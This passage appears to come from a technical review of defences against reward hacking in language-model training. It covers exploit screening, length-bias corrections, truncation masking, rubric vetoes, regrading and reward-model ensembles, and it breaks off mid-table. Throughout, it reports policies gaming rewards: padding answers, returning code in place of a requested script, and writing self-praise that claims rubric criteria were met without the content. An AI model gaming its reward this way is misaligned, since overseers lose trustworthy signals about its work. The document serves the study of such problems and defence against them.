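Wang and colleagues used GRIFT to screen a model's responses for exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, and stopped training before cheating became dominant. They then sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, removed suspected exploits and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They ran a similar experiment with programming problems. An alternative detector, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short at different points and checks how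 early the model can give the right answer.

To check the selections, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model still gave the correct answer, it had not depended on the hint. Of the mathematics responses that GRIFT retained, 88% passed this test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The trained models' accuracy without help from the hints also favoured GRIFT:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
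|---|---|---|
| Clean problems without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Problems with hints, no countermeasure | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| TRACE selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

On programming tasks, random selection and TRACE both left the model worse than before fine-tuning, so it matters which correct answers a developer keeps. But even GRIFT recovered only part of the performance the model could reach on clean problems.

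The 88% figure is the share of retained responses that were honest, so it does not measure how often GRIFT wrongly rejected honest responses. GRIFT could have discarded half of all honest responses and still reached 88%. Such losses may not matter much for one round of fine-tuning, because the developer can sample more responses to replace them, unless the lost responses mostly used one unusual method.

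## Penalties on long answers

Padding is text that makes an answer longer without improving it. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a way to correct for padding, describes it as the most common reward hack in practice. Padding seems easier to catch than the cheating in programs and medical answers that monitors had to recognise in the last section, because a computer can count words. But many good answers are also long, so a filter based only on length lowers their reward too.

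### How reward models came to favour length

In training from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard formula turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula does not account for why people chose an answer. If they tend to choose longer ones, the reward model can predict their choices better by adding points for length, and the policy can then earn those points by writing more. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that length often outweighed other features of an answer in this kind of training. More data of the same kind would not help, because the bias is in people's choices.

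Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used conversations collected by Anthropic, in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma2-9B, an open Google model, agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they preferred the shorter one.

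People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Zhao and colleagues note that a thorough explanation with evidence usually beats a short, vague one, and that some users ask for detail. Length is therefore partly linked to quality, and a good correction would remove only the reward for length that doesn't reflect quality.

### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction subtracts a constant times the length of the answer:

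reward = quality score − λ × length

Developers measure length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Suppose λ is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens:

| Answer | Quality score | Tokens | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.9 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shorter | 0.7 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The better answer gets the lower reward, because it scores only 0.2 higher before the penalty and the penalty on its 600 extra tokens is 0.3. It would get the higher reward if the penalty were below about 0.33 per 1,000 tokens. If GRPO compared only these two answers, the better one would have an advantage of −1 and the worse one +1, even though their rewards are close, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

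This example assumes that the reward model measures quality correctly. If the model had instead added 0.5 per 1,000 tokens to the true quality, its scores would have been 1.3 and 0.8, and the same penalty would have restored them to 0.9 and 0.7. A fixed penalty works well if every token inflates the score by the same amount and the developer knows that amount.

Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A length penalty large enough to cancel the early rise keeps growing after scores level off, so it lowers the scores of long answers too much.

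### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* corrects for length inside the reward model, which has two outputs instead of one. Training pushes the effect of length into one output and the effect of quality into the other. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output. The method still assumes a linear relation between length and reward.

Zhao and colleagues drop that assumption in their method, FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. They then train a second, much smaller model to predict the reward from the length of each answer alone, which gives a curve of how reward varies with length. Next, they train the reward model further to keep predicting people's choices while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the curve. They alternate between training the two models so that the curve tracks whatever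 bias remains.

The next table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model agreed with people:

| Correction | Qwen2.5-7B, longer answer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
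| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Every correction made the reward model better at recognising good short answers and worse at recognising good long ones. When people preferred the longer of two answers, FiMi-RM on Gemma2-9B raised the share of cases in which the model chose the shorter one from 19% to 31%. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is not a real loss of judgement, because a model can get all of these pairs right just by counting words. That is a fair point about the model's understanding, and some of the human choices were probably biased too. But rejecting a good long answer still trains the policy away from good work, whatever the reason the model used to prefer that answer.

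To see the effect on a trained policy, Zhao and colleagues let each reward model choose the better answer in 8,000 pairs, then used DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on such choices. GPT-4 compared the results with answers from before this training. The win rates below adjust for GPT-4's own preference for length:

| Correction | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, average tokens | Gemma2-9B, win rate | Gemma2-9B, average tokens |
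|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 254 | 57.4% | 267 |
| Fixed penalty | 57.7% | 227 | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 58.0% | 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 174 | 59.5% | 189 |

The fixed penalty shortened answers by 6% to 11%, slightly lowering quality on one model and slightly raising it on the other. ODIN also changed quality very little, though it shortened Gemma2-9B's answers by 20%. FiMi-RM cut length by about 30% and improved quality on both models. These results suggest that much of the removed text was padding. However, FiMi-RM's developers ran the rival methods themselves, and DPO gives a policy far fewer chances to find a reward model's remaining weaknesses than reinforcement learning does.

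*Beyond Reward Hacking* tests its correction with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues assume that changing only the length of an answer should leave its reward unchanged. They cannot test this directly because it is very hard to write a 50-token version of a 100-token answer that is otherwise the same. Instead, they use causal regularisation, which sorts answers into groups by length and penalises the reward model during training if the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

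If long answers are better on average, this method removes a real difference along with the bias. A second version reduces the problem by applying the rule separately to preferred and rejected answers. Long answers can then receive higher rewards on average if people prefer them more often.

Policies trained with either version had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a fixed length penalty, even when only the best runs of each method were compared. As the regularisation became stronger, the reward model's highest-ranked answers became shorter. The comparison covers one 8-billion-parameter model, and win rates cannot show whether answers got worse on questions that needed long ones.

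### When the bias reverses

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models now penalize long answers too much. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average) for each. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be longer, averaging 477 words.

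They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the result after a correction by the researchers:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
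| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% result came almost entirely from a preference for long answers. The four newer models were biased against long answers. With the Allen Institute's model, the incorrect solution beat a concise correct one 19% of the time and a verbose correct one 44% of the time.

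A 477-word solution to a school problem probably deserves a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for length, but did not test versions of the same models trained without that curation.

Measuring the correlation between score and length, a common check for length bias, would not have revealed the reversal. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, the Allen Institute model's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with length. This correlation is calculated across answers to many questions, so it can be positive even if the model gives a lower score to the longer of two answers to the same question. A developer who relied on it might have increased the length penalty and made the bias against long answers worse.

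To make their correction, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on verbose and concise versions of the same correct solutions. The average difference gave a direction associated with verbosity, which they removed from the activations before the model computed a score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, which measures general performance, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the models chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected rewards.

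### Reasoning cut off at the limit

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering. Some developers have rewarded length to encourage this, and *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited such rewards. Developers also set a maximum length to limit the cost of training. A rollout that reaches the limit stops before its final answer, so the checker marks it wrong.

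A response cut off at the length limit may contain sound reasoning and might have reached the right answer if the limit were higher, although it is not strictly a genuine output because it does not answer the question. In *PAEC* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, about a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model learned to write less.

Length limits affect hard problems most, because those problems need the longest reasoning. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), more than 75% of a small reasoning model's responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on the easier MATH-500. The paper also found that training under an 8,192-token limit improved the model's token efficiency by 71%, which explains why developers are willing to use such a limit.

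*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two less severe treatments. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and by default they penalised cut-off rollouts. They first replaced this penalty with masking, which is screening applied to cut-off rollouts. They later added a graded penalty. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 as they added each change to the ones before it:

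| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO with cut-off rollouts penalised | 30% |
| Masking added | 36% |
| Looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| Graded penalty added | 41% |

Two further changes brought the score to 50%. One of them added a point by giving longer rollouts more weight in the update, which strengthens both the reward for good long reasoning and the penalty for long stretches of gibberish. Masking clearly helped, adding six points. The three points from the graded penalty are harder to interpret because they come on top of earlier changes and the paper does not test the penalty on its own.

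The graded penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the limit of 20,480:

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer within the length limit always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, no matter how short the wrong one is. The 800-token answer in the earlier example had no such guarantee.

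GRPO could still magnify a small penalty. If one rollout in a group of eight correct ones is penalised, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 0.01 or a full veto. The full version of *DAPO* avoids this by dropping groups in which every answer is correct.

### Why masking stops helping

Masking removes the penalty for sound but unfinished reasoning, but it also removes the penalty for rambling. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model, compares masking with a negative reward at four successive length limits. At each limit, both versions started from the same model:

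| Length limit in tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| About 8,000 | Masking clearly better |
| About 16,000 | Masking slightly better |
| About 24,000 | Nearly equal |
| About 32,000 | Negative reward better |

At the shortest length limit, about 30% of rollouts were initially cut off, so giving them a negative reward would have penalized a lot of potentially good reasoning. As the limit rose, fewer rollouts reached it, and encouraging concision became more useful than protecting cut-off rollouts from the penalty.

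The differences at the longest limit are small:

| Benchmark | Masking | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score is 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could be due to chance. But training with the negative reward gave higher scores on all four benchmarks, and still did when the researchers doubled the maximum length at test time. The evidence that masking stops helping is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Results at short limits also vary, and the Skywork developers saw no clear benefit from masking at about 8,000 tokens.

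*Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, suggests another reason why the limit matters. Some cut-off rollouts are stuck repeating the same text, and their share grew during training. The study found that masking helped on tasks that needed short or medium-length reasoning but had little effect on those that needed very long reasoning. When the limit is generous, an unfinished rollout is more likely to be stuck in a loop. The same rule can therefore reject mostly promising work at a limit of 8,000 tokens and mostly worthless text at 32,000.

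A tight limit may still be useful early in training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the stage at about 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after the next stage, at about 16,000 tokens, the model reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The researchers suspect that the tight limit taught the model to reason more concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later.

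Developers can also vary the penalty with the question. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes penalties that encourage short answers to easy questions and allow longer reasoning on hard ones. If the penalty in the first example fell to 0.1 per 1,000 tokens for a hard question, the 800-token answer would score higher, at 0.82 to 0.68. Varying the penalty requires a reliable estimate of difficulty, since answers to a hard question misjudged as easy would still get the full penalty.

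## Vetoes in writing and image generation

An essay or a picture has no answer key, and no test suite can run it. To train on such tasks, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model acts as the verifier and decides whether the output meets each criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give an example from RubricHub Science, a collection of science questions with rubrics. The question asks how the pH of water depends on temperature, and its criteria include these three:

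| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 | 10 |
| Mentions that the self-ionisation of water absorbs heat | 9 |
| Notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of measurement | 4 |

The reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the rubric had only these three criteria, an answer that met the first and last would earn 14/23, or 0.61. Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, such as medical advice that omits an important warning.

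### Higher scores and worse answers

A policy can learn to meet more criteria while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two verifiers. They checked the verifiers' decisions against a panel of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

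At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit. In the medical run, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both verifiers often gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

Even accurate marking did not make the answers better overall. The researchers compared the medical model trained with the stronger verifier to the same model before training. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

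| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Each extra claim may satisfy another criterion but may also be false. A length penalty would discourage the padding, but a short false claim could still earn credit. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. Language models judged which answers were better overall, and no doctors made that comparison.

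### When one violation cancels the reward

Developers can add criteria that describe exploits, but a policy can afford to fail one of them if it passes enough of the others. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore turn these criteria into vetoes:

r_veto = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Here r is the share of all criteria that the answer meets. Each s is 1 if the answer passes the corresponding anti-exploit criterion and 0 if it fails, so failing any of the k anti-exploit criteria makes the reward zero.

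CARE adds these criteria during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view. At each step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, it looks for the largest difference in quality between the two answers and adds or sharpens an ordinary criterion.

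In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric checked only whether the output was a script, and the policy returned Python code. CARE added a criterion that required a broadcast script and ruled out a programming script.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of them a veto. Under ordinary averaging, an exploit that fails only the veto would score 0.9, while an honest answer that meets half the criteria, including the veto, would score 0.5. The veto lowers the exploit's score to 0, so the honest answer ranks higher. But if the verifier wrongly decides that an excellent answer fails the veto, that answer also scores 0 instead of 0.9 and ranks below the mediocre one.

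Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the method and tested each on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions:

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Anti-exploit criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, but no reference answer for the judge | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
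| Vetoes and sharper quality criteria (full CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Vetoes beat averaging on all three benchmarks. The fourth row shows how much that advantage depends on detecting exploits reliably. Two frontier models audited the judge's decisions that an exploit had occurred. With a reference answer, both auditors rejected 4.3% of the decisions. Without one, both rejected 17.6% and they disagreed about another 17.1%. The policy trained on those less reliable decisions did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench than the policy trained with the fixed rubric. This is the most direct sign in the paper that mistaken vetoes do harm, although the judge's mistakes could also have damaged the criteria it rewrote.

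The audit covers the decision to add a veto, but a sensible veto can still reject good answers later. After the policy mixed Chinese characters into an Arabic answer, CARE added a criterion that allowed only Arabic. A strict verifier might reject a good Arabic answer for giving a medicine's brand name in Latin letters. Li and colleagues say their additions close loopholes without penalising legitimate answers, but they do not count the good answers whose scores the vetoes set to zero.

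### How small errors add up

A genuine output has to pass every veto to keep its reward. If each veto wrongly fires on a share e of genuine outputs, and the errors are independent, then the share that k vetoes reject is:

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

With an error rate of 3%, the losses grow quickly:

| Number of vetoes | Genuine outputs rejected | Expected losses among 16 genuine outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.5 |
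| 2 | 5.9% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 14.1% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 26.3% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 45.6% | 7.3 |

To keep the total rate of wrongful rejections at 3% with ten vetoes, the developer would need each veto to misfire on no more than about 0.3% of genuine outputs. A veto that looks accurate when tested alone may therefore be too inaccurate to use alongside nine others.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The total share of good outputs rejected can range from 3%, if all ten vetoes misfire on the same outputs, to 30%, if no two misfire on the same output. Complete overlap loses the fewest outputs, but they may all be in one unusual style.

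An error rate of 3% is plausible for current verifiers. In 3.2% of all medical judgements in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B denied credit that the panel would have given. The rate must be higher among only the criteria that the answers met. However, most of the criteria checked whether something was present, and a verifier may make different mistakes when it checks for an exploit.

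CARE's short training limited how many vetoes a prompt could accumulate. Each prompt appeared about three times, and a new criterion took effect only at the next appearance. If each appearance added at most one veto, few prompts can have had more than two by their last appearance. A longer run could keep adding vetoes, and the formula has no way to remove one after the policy stops using the exploit.

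### A narrower veto for images

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) designed a milder veto. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, with three rewards. A preference model, trained on about 5 million human votes between pairs of images, predicts how much people will like an image. A faithfulness rubric checks that the image contains what the prompt requested. A constraint rubric penalises unrequested additions.

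The researchers first trained without vetoes and examined 205 of the resulting model's failures. They found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They then wrote a detector for each exploit and trained a second model with vetoes.

Before combining the rewards, the training code rescales each one so that zero is the average for the batch. The veto then acts on the preference score, z:

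- If no relevant detector fires, z stays the same.
- If one fires and z is positive, z becomes 0.
- If one fires and z is zero or negative, z stays the same.

The next table applies this to three invented images. No constraint rubric applies to their prompt, so the total is the preference score plus the faithfulness score.

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Total without veto | Total if a detector fires |
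|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive and faithful | +1.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Plain and faithful | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Attractive but unfaithful | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

If a detector wrongly flags only the first image, that image loses its credit for being attractive but keeps its credit for following the prompt, so it still scores higher than the other two. CARE's formula would have removed both credits, as the gates in iCoder's GPU tasks did when they gave a correct, fast program zero. The image can still be ranked too low, because an equally faithful image that is only slightly more attractive than average would now score higher.

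As a second protection, the photorealism detector runs only when realism would conflict with the prompt, based on labels that a language model assigns in advance. Otherwise, it could penalise a good photograph that the user had asked for. The detector also compares each image with one that the untrained model made for the same prompt, so it measures a shift towards realism rather than style alone. The garbled-text detector runs on every image, so it could wrongly flag invented runes that the user had requested.

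The third choice is to give no reward for passing a detector. If passing earned points, the policy could collect them by learning whatever satisfies the detector, such as leaving the lettering off a shop sign, since an image without text cannot contain garbled text. Without that reward, an image with correct lettering gains nothing from passing, but it also does not have to compete with blank signs that have earned a bonus.

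Ban and colleagues tested these choices separately. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each trained model beat the untrained model, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first column is for training with the researchers' own preference model, and the second is for training with PickScore, a public one.

| Training | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
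| Vetoes where relevant | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Vetoes on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Reward for passing detectors | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the first two models | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Using detectors as vetoes worked much better than rewarding the policy for passing them. Applying vetoes only to relevant prompts gained 7.6 points with the researchers' own preference model and almost nothing with PickScore, though a second judge, GPT-5.4, favoured this restriction in both cases. The 7.6 points are an indirect estimate of the harm irrelevant vetoes can do.

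The researchers found a similar problem when they applied the constraint rubric to every prompt. A painter asked for a country road in an Impressionist style could reasonably add flowers, but the rubric would count them as a violation. Restricting the rubric to prompts that call for strict adherence raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with their own preference model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. Two of the researchers checked the labels for 400 prompts. They considered 278 of these flexible, but the labelling model had classed 20 of those as strict, so the rubric would still be wrongly applied to about 7% of flexible prompts. The researchers do not report a similar check of the labels that switch on the photorealism veto.

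Even the best version of the veto did not produce a higher overall win rate than training without detectors. The vetoed model more often won because of faithfulness or clean text, while the model trained without vetoes did particularly well on composition and style. The vetoed model also lost clearly to the untrained model on 234 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 for the model without vetoes. Averaging the two models' weights gave a better result than either, which suggests that the vetoes improved some abilities but weakened others.

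Human votes support the overall recipe but are weak evidence for the veto. On Arena, a public site where people choose between two images without knowing which models made them, the untrained model was rated 1,133, the model without vetoes 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202. That last 12-point gain is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 13, and Arena users did not rate the vetoed model on its own. Each result also comes from a single training run. Ban and colleagues did not count how many good images their detectors vetoed.

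The researchers trained a second image model, Ideogram 4, without vetoes because they saw no clear exploits in its outputs. Waiting for evidence of an exploit before adding a veto avoids the wrongful rejections that an unnecessary one would cause.

### Marking suspicious answers again

A developer can also treat a flag as a reason to check again. Wang and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to praise its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on answers from a stronger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score, then trained it with rubric rewards on RubricHub Science. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the response met the rubric criteria. The excerpt in the paper contains no derivation, but the verifier gave the answer full marks.

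After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. The researchers sent the flagged answers back to the same verifier, Qwen3-32B, and told it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone. The verifier also had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

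| Scoring stage | Average score, all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Vetoing every flagged answer would have lowered scores more than regrading did. The 1,014 unflagged answers make up about a quarter of the total, so even with perfect scores they could contribute only 0.248 to the average. The flagged answers must therefore have kept an average score of at least 0.2 after regrading. If the regrading was right, many of them contained real content as well as self-praise, and a veto would have given that content no credit.

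Regrading also makes a crude detector safer to use. In another run, the policy wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss instead of discussing it. The researchers flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", but they acknowledge that this rule can also flag valid step-by-step advice. Good instructions that would lose all credit under a veto are instead graded again. *TinyV* similarly rechecks rejected mathematics answers, but regrading can remove credit as well as restore it.

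Wang and colleagues used the regraded scores only to measure the damage after training, never as the reward, so the experiment cannot show how a policy would adapt to them. They also do not count good answers that lost credit. They do report results for a comparison model that was first trained to match the stronger model's word-by-word predictions on text the comparison model had written. The search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. The drop was small mostly because so few answers were regraded. The flagged answers lost roughly 0.3 on average, and the paper does not establish how much of that loss they deserved.

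The comparison model may be the more useful result, because its training prevented most of the exploits without a filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model learned to praise itself from the answers it was fine-tuned on, and that reinforcement learning then rewarded this behavior.

### Dropping criteria or repairing them

Another way to soften a rubric is to leave out some criteria at random during training, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. If the reward is an equally weighted average of the criteria and the training code uses a random half each time, an answer's expected score is the same as with the full list. Any benefit would have to come from the extra variation between updates. The code should also use the same half for every answer in a group, or answers would gain or lose advantage by chance.

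Randomly dropping vetoes changes the expected reward. If each of the ten vetoes in the earlier example is active half the time, they wrongly reject about 14% of genuine outputs instead of 26%. But an exploit that scores 0.9 and that only one veto catches would get an average reward of 0.45, so training would favor the exploit if the policy's honest answers score 0.4.

Repairing the rubric before training avoids that trade-off. If the original criterion had asked for a sports broadcast script, the Python program would have failed it and CARE would not have needed a veto. A developer can also split a criterion with several requirements into separate criteria. The verifier then has fewer chances to give full credit for partial work, and a good answer that omits one part loses only that part's weight.

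Developers cannot foresee every exploit, however. Li and colleagues added two general anti-exploit criteria before training, which raised all three benchmark scores slightly above the fixed rubric's, to 2.4, 82.0 and 64.9. The policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked at around step 100 with the fixed rubric, but began to decline only after about step 220 with the extra criteria.

Repairs can also make a rubric too strict. For a question about music and plant growth, CARE changed a criterion that called for specific studies into one that required at least two named studies or experiments. A careful answer that explained why the evidence was weak might fail that criterion, while an answer with invented studies might pass. As an ordinary criterion, it would take away only part of the careful answer's reward. Developers could test each new criterion on several good answers that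 take different approaches before making it a veto.

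## Penalties on unfamiliar behaviour

A veto can only stop an exploit that a developer has noticed or predicted. Some defences avoid this limit by penalising any output that looks unfamiliar. They do this because a learned reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data, and training a policy for high scores tends to produce outputs that the model overrates. But an unusually good output is also unfamiliar, so the penalty can lower its reward too.

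Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that similarly trained reward models can disagree about new outputs. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data, with different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data, with a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks.

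### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. If their scores differ widely, the output is probably unfamiliar. There are two standard ways to turn the disagreement into a lower reward:

- Lowest score: reward = min(r₁, …, rₖ)
- Mean minus spread: reward = mean(r) − λ × spread(r)

The spread is usually the standard deviation, and the developer chooses the constant λ. Suppose three reward models score a routine answer 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, and an original one 5, 7 and 9:

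| Rule | Routine answer | Original answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 7.00 | Original |
| Lowest score | 5.90 | 5.00 | Routine |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 5.92 | 5.37 | Routine |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 5.96 | 6.18 | Original |

The order changes when λ is about 0.64. Any larger value ranks the original answer below the routine one, which is wrong if the original answer deserves a 7 but right if it is an exploit that fooled the third model. The three scores are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to choose λ.

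Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five much smaller models to imitate it. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to mimic disagreement between people. They first used the ensembles for best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates many answers and the reward model selects one. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither rule reduced true reward, but a plain average of the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

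At least on average, then, these rules gained more by stopping exploits than they lost by rejecting good answers. However, Coste and colleagues warn that the lowest-score rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives. For the second rule, Coste and colleagues subtract the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and they got the best selection results with λ at 0.5. In the example above, that would give the original answer 5.67 and the routine one almost 6.00, so the original answer would be rejected, even though it was kept in the table with the same λ.

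An ensemble can reject an original answer and still miss any exploit that all its members reward. An exploit that scored 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 would beat both answers in the example under every rule in the table. Eisenstein and colleagues tried to make the members' mistakes more varied by pretraining five models separately, which worked better than fine-tuning one pretrained model five times. Policies trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

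### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes pessimism, the general principle behind these rules: the less certain the reward model is, the lower the reward should be. An ensemble is only one way to estimate that uncertainty.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and a small second network. They train the second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so the size of its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The selection rule then combines this error, as a penalty, with the reward model's score. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, as the penalty's weight increases:

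| Weight of the penalty | Best accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
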